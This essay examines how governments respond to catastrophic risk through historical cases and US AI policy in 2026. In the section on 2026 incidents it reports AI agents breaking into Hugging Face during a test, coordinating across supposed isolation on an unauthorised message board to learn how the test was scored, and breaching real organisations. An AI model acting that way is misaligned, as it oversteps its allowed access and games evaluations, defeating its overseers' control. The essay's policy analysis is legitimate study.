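Schubert introduced the term sleepwalk bias in 2016, after looking at predictions that had turned out too gloomy. Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert a bloody revolution. Others predicted environmental disasters, shortages of raw materials, or a collapse of computer systems on 1 January 2000. Schubert argued that in most of these cases a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked hard to prevent it, and that the forecasters had failed to allow for that work.

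Schubert suggested two causes. Extending a trend takes less thought than working out how people will react to it, and people also confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless somebody acts. An engineer who says that a dam will burst may mean either. If the owner repairs the dam and it holds, the statement was wrong as a prediction, but the engineer was still right to make it. Schubert noted that saying flatly that the dam will burst may be the better way to get it repaired, because listeners can dismiss a warning about what happens "if nobody acts" when they know that somebody will.

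People who say a rival government will never restrain its developers may be predicting what it will do, or they may be giving a warning in the hope of shaming it into acting. Their claim supports racing only if they mean it as a prediction.

Schubert did not say that people never sleepwalk into disasters. He called the bias one consideration, which other considerations might outweigh, and he thought it would be dangerous to work less on preventing catastrophes because of it. His readers pointed out that he had mostly picked disasters that didn't happen. People also saw the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries coming, and suffered them anyway. A fair test would need a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to put together. In reply to such comments, Schubert listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

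1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
2. Nobody can tell whether it will happen, or the people who would have to act cannot easily observe it.
3. It is visible but not vivid enough to outweigh more immediate concerns, especially for voters.
4. Conflict gets in the way, or each party hopes that others will bear the cost.
5. The problem is technically harder than it looked.

He gave the financial crisis as an example of the second condition, and AGI as a possible example. Climate change illustrates both the third and the fourth. He guessed that people don't distinguish enough between these situations, so they sometimes underestimate sleepwalking but more often overestimate it.

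Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued in late 2023 that many stories about AI catastrophe relied on an assumption he called "inattentive humanity". He traced it partly to Yudkowsky, who had once pictured a small team building a superintelligence in a basement within weeks or hours. In that scenario, governments do nothing because they see no sign of the danger. Barnett considered the scenario very unlikely by 2023, because companies were releasing steadily more capable systems to the public over years.

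Barnett cited the reaction to AI that year. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, Congress had held hearings, and leading scientists had signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. AI had done little harm by then and had barely affected the economy, so Barnett expected a much stronger reaction as its effects grew. He put the probability that the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models before 2035 at 60 to 90%. He concluded that campaigners should worry more about the quality of the rules than about whether there would be any.

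President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, which counts against the idea that governments only add to their responses over time. But the period the forecast covers won't end for years.

Yudkowsky and Soares complain that officials leave the problem to the companies, which is a reason to doubt that attention will lead to action. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they take the slogan about winning the race as further evidence. They argue that nobody can win a race to a superintelligence that nobody can control, so a politician who wants to win must be assuming that engineers will solve the technical problem. They allow that such politicians may only be thinking of better chatbots. They also fear that officials will treat AI as a normal technology and try to protect it from overregulation. These points are a good answer to anyone who takes a summit or a hearing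 as proof that a government believes in the danger. They count for less against Barnett's forecast, because he expected officials to change their minds as researchers demonstrated the risks in real systems.

A large response can also be badly aimed, as Barnett conceded. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that Congress passed with bipartisan support. It made breaking a digital lock illegal even when the copying itself was lawful, and some critics think it discouraged cryptography research. Barnett also conceded that if controlling advanced AI is extremely difficult, no ordinary amount of regulation will be enough. He saw no strong evidence that it is that difficult, but one of his critics replied that there was no strong evidence to the contrary either. The history of governments can't settle this disagreement, because it is about the technology.

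### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is the largest recent test of how governments respond to a fast-growing danger. According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the World Health Organization learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and alerted every government on 5 January. Chinese experts confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. On 30 January, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, the organisation declared an international emergency, its highest level of alert. Its advisers believed that countries could still interrupt the spread if they acted strongly.

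Most governments did not act on the warning in February 2020, which the panel called a "lost month". It found that they had failed to appreciate the threat and did not know how to respond, and that waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting while they were uncertain. They were therefore partly unconvinced and partly unable to act. The exceptions support this explanation. East and south-east Asian countries that had suffered from SARS, a related disease, in 2003 had since set up central agencies and clear chains of command, and several of them contained the new virus early.

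Then almost every government acted within a few weeks. *A year of living distantly* (Phillips, Zhang and Petherick, 2021) uses an Oxford database that scores the strictness of each country's closures and restrictions from 0 to 100. At the beginning of March 2020, 90% of countries scored between 0 and 25. By the end of the month, 90% scored between 45 and 95, although most had not recorded any deaths when they tightened their rules. In April, almost 70% of countries had compulsory stay-at-home orders or curfews. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic response on other health research* reports that more than 4.5 billion people, about 58% of the world's population, were living under full or partial lockdowns and curfews that month.

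Few people had expected this. *Are Lockdowns Effective in Managing Pandemics?*, a paper critical of lockdowns, points out that earlier pandemic plans mentioned them only as a last resort, if at all. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, an online essay from mid-2020, collected failed predictions (X-risks, or existential risks, threaten humanity's survival or long-term future). Behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than they expected. The computer scientist Wei Dai predicted on 1 March that between 190 and 760 million people would eventually die. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021. Some of that gap arose because early data exaggerated how many patients would need a hospital, but forecasters also underestimated how forcefully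 governments and ordinary people would react.

The essayist concluded that people react to an imminent danger more strongly than many forecasters think, but that they plan ahead just as badly as forecasters fear and react less once the threat recedes. Phillips and colleagues found something similar in countries that imposed several lockdowns. Most waited for more cases before each new lockdown. The Philippines ordered people to stay at home when it had 19 new cases a day, then at about 560, then at about 2,500. Australia, which had nearly eliminated the virus, locked down at lower counts each time, first at about 330 cases a day, then at 60, 19 and 5.

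Whether a late response is good enough depends on the hazard. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, each infected person infected three or four others on average. The essayist argued that the same late measures would have worked perfectly if that number had been between 1.5 and 2, and would have been hopeless if it had been 8. So the pandemic is good evidence that governments will eventually take drastic measures, but not that they will take them in time.

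The harm from COVID-19 came within weeks and was clear by March 2020, when hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing. Anyone could see from daily case counts whether matters were improving. The response burdened almost everyone, but not equally. *Expert independent panel calls for urgent reform of pandemic prevention and response* (2021) estimated that the world lost 7 trillion dollars of output in 2020 and that the pandemic had pushed as many as 125 million more people into extreme poverty. Governments accepted losses on that scale, which makes it hard to argue that they will never sacrifice economic growth for safety.

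One of the essay's readers objected that people who stayed at home protected themselves as well as others, whereas a company that stops training AI bears the whole cost of stopping and receives only a small share of the benefit.

### The ozone layer

Governments acted much earlier on the ozone layer, which shields the earth from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine as they broke down, which destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European producers resisted wider limits, and many in the industry disputed the theory. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which newspapers called a hole.

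Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave poorer countries ten more years. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. When they did, the parties agreed on a complete phase-out, and rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones comply. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

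The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is the best example of governments limiting a profitable technology before it had done most of its damage, but the conditions were unusually good. The harm was invisible but easy to explain, because people already feared skin cancer and could look at maps of the ozone hole. It developed over decades, leaving time to negotiate. A handful of chemical companies bore most of the cost, and they could make money from the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986.

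The United States also had reason to act whatever other countries did. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that even if the United States cut CFCs alone, the benefits to Americans would exceed the costs many times over. The American government therefore faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. None of Schubert's five conditions applied strongly by 1987, so the success is weak evidence of how governments behave when several of them do.

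The two cases mainly involve a shared danger. A pessimist could accept that governments react to viruses and chemicals and still think they won't give up weapons, because a rival gains when they hold back.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Officials and scientists, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had drafted a plan for international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, made important changes to the plan and presented it to a United Nations commission on 14 June. According to OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office, he demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, with no veto in the Security Council. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention banning the possession, production and use of atomic weapons.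 Measures to ensure compliance would come only after the ban took effect, and the veto would remain.

The two governments disagreed mainly about who should go first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the United States would have reduced its arsenal in stages, each after a further stage of international control had taken effect. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before serious talks on control. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without any way to check that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own.

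American officials also expected to remain the only ones with the bomb for years. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), General Leslie Groves, who had led the project to build it, thought the Soviet Union would need another decade or two to make its own. Baruch came to believe that the United States could insist on its own terms. "After all, we've got it and they haven't", he said. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch presented his plan.

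Soviet leaders believed the plan was a device to preserve the American monopoly. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes telegrams between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that show more movement than the public debate did. Atomic Archive writes that neither side budged in six months, but in October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked like opposition to any inspection. In November, Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because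 the Soviet Union could block it in the Council.

Holloway warns against taking these telegrams as sincere. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative also helped him deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Gromyko's first remark describes an unwilling government, but the second leaves open that it might have given up the bomb if it had expected the United States to do the same.

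Both governments were able to sign an agreement, but each was unwilling to accept the risks of the other's order of steps. Nobody made an offer that required the United States to disarm earlier, so it is impossible to know whether Stalin would have accepted one. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail, including conflicting interests around the world and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. They find that by the middle of 1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had in international control.

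Zaidi and Dafoe also find reasons for optimism in this history. A proposal that would normally have seemed naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, and some hard-headed officials supported it. But the support was shallow, and some of it was cynical. They add that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they put more weight on how officials formed their beliefs than on the outcome itself. The American mistake about timing therefore matters. Officials who expected to keep their monopoly for ten or twenty years had little reason to compromise, and they might have bargained differently if they had expected to keep it for three.

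### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the strongest evidence for the view that a rival will cheat. President Nixon had unilaterally ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The convention then banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it provided for no inspections. A state that suspected a breach could only complain to the Security Council, where the states most suspected of cheating had vetoes.

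The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, helped to administer it, and expanded its own biological weapons programme. In the 1970s, it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise while working on weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it until two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

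American officials had thought that biological weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear ones, so they saw little to gain from cheating and little need for inspectors. They misjudged what the Soviet military would want. Many Soviet officials wrongly believed that the United States had secretly kept its own programme going, and Alibek later wrote that he had believed it himself. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has suggested that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports about secret weapons research. If so, the United States helped create the belief that led the Soviet Union to cheat.

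That would mean the Soviet Union was conditionally willing to comply at first, but the explanation is weak. Moscow never pressed for the inspections that could have tested its suspicion, and it kept expanding a programme it could have closed. It was more likely unwilling to comply, at least until the late 1980s, when civilian leaders may not have fully controlled what the military was doing.

Pessimists can reasonably conclude that signing a treaty doesn't prove compliance when nobody can inspect. The case gives weaker support to the claim that a state loses its security if it alone shows restraint. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally and the Soviet Union cheated for two decades, yet the balance of power hardly changed, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A rival's secret lead in superintelligence might be more dangerous.

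### Kennedy's forecast of nuclear proliferation

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Kennedy was giving a warning in Schubert's sense, though many people quote it as a failed prediction. In the same answer he said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful", and he was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. He and his successors then worked to prevent what he feared. The United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed on little else, both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, and in 1968 they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections.

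Most of the states that held back could have built a nuclear bomb. Sweden had a serious programme and abandoned it. South Korea and Taiwan stopped theirs under American pressure, and both depended on American protection. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Guarantees, inspections, threats and changes of government altered what states wanted, so the belief that every capable government would want the weapon was mistaken, or at least incomplete. This counts against premise 3 of the argument for racing, which holds that no terms, checks or threats would change a rival's mind.

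But the treaty required little of the two superpowers. They agreed to stop other countries from getting the weapons they already had, and went on building thousands of warheads themselves. An AI agreement under which Washington and Beijing restrained only third countries would closely resemble it, but getting them to restrain each other would be much harder.

### Why states keep or break agreements

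The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. Each government has a chance to shape the terms to its interests during negotiation, officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to reconsider it every year, and most governments accept that they ought to honour their commitments. The scholars attributed most breaches to three causes rather than to calculation. The text may be vague enough for both sides to claim they are complying, the government may lack the money, staff or authority to make its own citizens obey, or the treaty may require economic changes that take years. To improve compliance, they favoured clarifying the rules, sharing information and paying for help, and they doubted that sanctions would do much good.

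The Montreal Protocol offers two examples of violations that were later corrected. In 1995, Russia, whose economy was collapsing, said it couldn't end its production of CFCs on time. Foreign donors helped pay to close the factories, which stopped production around the end of 2000. In 2018, scientists reported large new emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas. They used data from monitoring stations to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China, where private firms had been using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government had not planned these breaches, but it had failed to enforce the ban on its own territory. After outsiders detected the problem, the authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

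George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance with treaties may be weak evidence of cooperation, because states mostly sign treaties that require roughly what they would have done anyway. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that deep agreements usually increase the reward for cheating and so need stronger enforcement. If they are right, good compliance with shallow treaties can't justify confidence that states would comply with a strict limit on AI.

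A deeper treaty needs better inspections only if the gain from cheating grows by a larger factor than the loss each side suffers when the treaty collapses. In the example of the invented states Arden and Boral, with no risk of catastrophe, inspectors needed a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat in time. There, the agreement was worth 4 to each side, undetected cheating 5, and a race 2. If a deeper agreement is worth 6 and undetected cheating 9, while a race is still worth 2, inspectors need a chance of at least three in seven, or about 43%. If undetected cheating is worth only 8, the threshold remains one in three. An AI agreement would probably need better inspections as it deepened if successful cheating could bring a decisive advantage.

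The ozone case supports both sides. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries had cut their CFC emissions earlier and further than the protocol required, as Downs and his colleagues would expect. But the treaty's limits then tightened from a cut of one half to a complete ban within a few years, and its restrictions on trade with non-members gave those countries a strong reason to join. So a modest first agreement can be useful even if it only requires what the parties would have done anyway, provided it also creates the inspections and penalties that later, stricter limits would need.

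Vague treaty terms or a lack of resources cannot easily explain the Soviet biological weapons programme. Chayes and Chayes never denied that deliberate cheating happens, and their account works best for treaties on trade or pollution, where one breach rarely threatens a country's survival. In security matters, states often avoid agreements altogether. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is partly because inspections good enough to catch cheating may reveal too much about the inspected state.

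### How AI differs from these cases

Zaidi and Dafoe list ways in which AI differs from early nuclear technology, most of which suggest that AI will be harder to control.

| | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| Economic value | Unclear | Already large, in many industries |
| How people learn of the danger | From the destruction of two cities | From accident risks that are subtle or depend on theory |
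| Checking a rival from outside | Tests and missile sites are fairly easy to detect | Harder, and controls on supplies would disrupt more business |
| Value of a further lead | Small once a state can retaliate after any attack | No obvious point at which it levels off |

The last row matters most for agreements between rivals. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate can tolerate a lot of cheating, because a few hundred extra warheads don't let its enemy win. If every advance in AI brings a further military advantage, a government can tolerate less cheating and will demand stricter inspections or refuse to sign.

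Other differences should make agreement easier. Soviet biological weapons threatened mainly other countries, whereas an AI that escapes control also threatens the country that built it. A government that believes this has a selfish reason to restrain its developers, as the American government had with CFCs. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that AI research is more public than the atomic project was, and that today's great powers know more about each other. Governments are therefore less likely to misjudge how soon a rival will catch up as badly as Groves did, although officials still argue about how long leads last. Zaidi and Dafoe considered great-power relations in 2021 less hostile to joint gains than those of 1946, but five more years of rivalry over chips have weakened that judgment. Chip production is concentrated in a few companies, as CFC production was, so governments have only a few producers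 to regulate, but no company has a safe substitute for frontier AI ready to sell, as DuPont had for CFCs.

AI risk also has no equivalent of the daily figures that drove the response to COVID-19. In March 2020, a minister could see deaths doubling every few days. There is no agreed measure of how close AI systems are to escaping control, and a test result that alarms one expert may look like a technical curiosity to another. AI meets Schubert's second condition for sleepwalking, and the rivalry between the United States and China meets the fourth. If AI capability rises suddenly, it will meet the first as well.

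In 2020, the essayist who collected the failed COVID-19 predictions imagined how governments might respond to AI that became dangerous over a couple of years. In this scenario, warning signs grow a little every day, and a few safety researchers raise the alarm without much effect. People fail to learn from smaller disasters, while officials say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change abruptly, and governments ban or restrict development just before the crisis or just too late. The AI incidents of 2026, and the mostly voluntary American measures that followed, would fit the middle of this scenario, but they would also fit one in which governments respond steadily and in time.

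A reader of the essay doubted that bans adopted so late would last more than several years, because better algorithms would undermine them. Preparing early may help gain time. The Asian countries that responded quickly to COVID-19 in 2020 had prepared after SARS, an earlier and smaller outbreak. A government not yet convinced of the danger from AI could likewise prepare now by setting up inspections and legal powers to stop a training run, and use them only if the evidence gets worse.

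## How the United States has responded to AI risk

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies tell the government when they trained very large models and what their safety tests found. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, promised to remove rules that slowed the industry. It also told a government testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and called for research on how AI systems work and how to control them.

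Before 2026, American officials had to rely mostly on forecasts and laboratory results. Real incidents occurred that year, so it is a fair test of whether the government responds to warnings.

### The warnings of 2026

In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

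Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, and reported a fourth incident in September. Later that month, OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed American government websites. The damage was tiny compared with the catastrophes researchers fear, but in each case a system went beyond what its developers intended. Also in September, several company heads called for a slower pace, and OpenAI asked for mandatory national regulation.

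The main responses by early December were these:

| Measure | Is it binding? | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for reports |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, confirmed in September | The commission can compel answers | Nothing more unless it brings a case |
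| White House accord, 29 September | No | Internal controls, outside auditors, oversight by the board |
| "Super Intelligence Force", October | No | Nothing directly |
| Federal permitting law, 3 December | Yes | New data centres must plan how to pay for or generate their power |
| Chip export bills, awaiting a final vote | Only if they pass | Stop selling advanced chips to China |

### Recognising the danger

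Trump dismissed the danger in September, telling a Los Angeles audience by phone that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He thought that people who attacked AI were helping those who didn't want it to succeed, possibly including China. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports his view that the United States needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

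Trump sounded more flexible when Ross Douthat interviewed him for CBS on 6 November, three days after his party lost both houses of Congress. Hindustan Times' *Trump reveals he threatened to jail AI Executive over security concerns* quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want them to put the country in "a deep second position". When Douthat asked whether he would work with Democrats on AI safety, he answered "Absolutely". He still considered the risk manageable and "not nearly as real as they talk". The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* points out that he left unclear how much regulation he would accept.

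By November, Trump sounded unconvinced but conditionally willing to act, since his stated objection to regulation was that China would get ahead. He told Douthat that "China has no guardrails", but China does regulate AI, so he was partly justifying American reluctance with a false belief. Later that month, he promised Asian and Pacific leaders that he would oppose any attempt to control the technology, so it is hard to tell whether his position had changed or only his tone.

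Many members of Congress take the danger more seriously than the president does. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI development a national emergency in a speech quoted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus plans to investigate incidents quickly, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Disbelief therefore explains the president's inaction better than it explains Congress's.

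### Building the means to assess it

The Commerce Department has had an institute for testing AI models since the Biden administration. The Trump administration kept it but removed the word "safety" from its name. The institute tests models that companies agree to submit, and no federal law requires them to do so.

The September accord would add outside auditors only if the companies choose to hire them. IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The government can't penalise a company for breaking it.

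The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry has more legal force, because the commission can order companies to produce documents. But Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. A body of this kind can advise the president and coordinate agencies, but it can't fine a developer or halt a training run unless an existing law gives some agency that power.

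A lack of legal authority doesn't explain every gap in the US response. Some lawyers doubted that the Defense Production Act could support Biden's reporting requirement, but Trump dropped the requirement before any court had ruled on the question, and he could restore it with another order. Reporting would barely slow companies down, so his failure to restore it after the July break-in suggests that he is unconvinced of the danger or that he objects to regulation even when the burden is small.

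Delay may also make AI systems harder to assess. Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it was becoming harder to understand why models behave as they do. If she is right, an institute that starts late will have to assess systems that its staff understand less well than today's.

### Binding the developers

The American laws that bind frontier developers on catastrophic risk come from the states. California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. Large developers must publish their plans for managing this risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and not punish employees who raise concerns. The penalty for a violation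 is at most a million dollars, which is trivial for firms that spend billions on data centres. New York's law is similar but requires reports within 72 hours, and Illinois also has a law. State laws can have national effects because a company is unlikely to build one model for California and another for everyone else. But these laws mainly require disclosure, so a developer that accurately describes a dangerous plan may still comply.

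The Trump administration has tried several times to override state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge these laws. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws without Congress. But legal pressure may weaken state laws even without a court victory. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law in court, and before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with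 a version that EPIC considers much weaker.

People who want a single federal standard can reasonably argue that fifty different laws would burden companies without making anyone safer. But the administration has not proposed a federal safety rule to replace the state ones, which makes this argument a weaker explanation of its actions. According to the Associated Press, its March framework asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. None of these aims concerns catastrophic risk. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggested that Democrats could align their bills with the framework to win over the White House, though they would probably have to add the rules on catastrophic risk themselves.

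### What Congress did after the warnings

Congress was slow to respond to the summer's incidents. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) described lawmakers in mid-September as more willing to regulate but unlikely to do so quickly. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window to act before the midterms "essentially shut". *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of the three safety bills before them to advance. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak one on electricity costs.

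After the election, Congress did pass a law on electricity costs. It requires new data centres to pay for the extra power they need or generate their own (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). It also speeds up federal approval of energy projects, which the White House expects to allow more data centres. So the main AI-related law Congress has passed since the midterms is binding, but it will probably accelerate AI development. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes what appears to be the same bill, which senators introduced in September and advanced on 9 November by 73 votes to 25. Trump signed the law on 3 December, so Congress and a hostile president can evidently pass a law within a few months when both want it.

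The proposals waiting for the new Congress are more ambitious. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, summarises several of them:

- The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
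- The AI Kill Switch Act would oblige companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Sanders and the Democrat Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until the government had created an agency to protect the public.

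The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would supply the authority that Arden's ministries lacked in the earlier illustration. Obernolte introduced the bill in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in didn't prompt it, though it may have improved the bill's chances. The superintelligence ban could cover more than its name suggests, because the bill's criteria include being able to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already entered secured systems without permission.

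Lawmakers disagree about how far a federal law should override state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws. Trahan now wants a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place, but Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. They also report that some incoming House committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them. These are ordinary obstacles to legislation, but they could delay a law too long given how fast AI is developing.

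From January, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, or 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Some Republicans already support safety bills, and Purser sees "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress, partly because several states have passed laws of their own. But if Trump remains opposed, the federal government will most likely be unable to act even though most of Congress wants to.

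Trump has told a story that suggests the executive branch can make AI companies change course without new laws. He told Douthat that officials had warned an executive at a big AI company to expect jail the next morning, and that the executive "totally changed everything". IBTimes UK notes that he gave no name, date or evidence, and nobody has confirmed the account. Even if it is true, such a threat is a poor substitute for a rule, because other companies can't tell from it what they are allowed to do.

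### How Congress responded to a different warning

Congress reacted faster to a warning about China. In late October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Lau and colleagues write that the case strengthened support in both parties for tighter export controls.

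By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that they cover chip sales to China, chipmaking equipment and the tracking of exported chips. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed. This suggests that members of Congress from both parties can still agree on strict rules for a powerful company when they see a threat from China. They have not yet done so for AI systems that escape control, although the comparison isn't entirely fair, because lawmakers had worked on the chip bills for months and could attach them to a bill that was certain to come to a vote.

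### Agreeing and enforcing limits

The United States has not agreed with any other state to limit AI development. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the two countries to exchange testing methods and warn each other of serious incidents. These measures would help both governments assess the danger but wouldn't restrict what either builds. The lack of international limits doesn't yet show that the United States is unwilling to accept them, since no government has publicly offered it a detailed plan for joint restraint with inspections. However, the president's speeches suggest that he might reject such an offer.

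It is easier to judge how well the United States would enforce limits, because export controls already require officials to find out where advanced chips go. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for suspected smuggling for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A department spokesman said officials had followed proper procedure. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in late November, after the scandal. An authority enforcing an AI agreement would need enough staff and independence to resist large companies, and this case gives reason to doubt that the department has either.

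### What voters want

Most Americans favour a more cautious approach than their government has taken. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, 64% said that AI was developing "too fast". In an exit poll for the midterms, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But that question combined AI with data centres, and many people who worry about electricity bills or nearby construction may care little about superintelligence. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that local concerns mattered a great deal.

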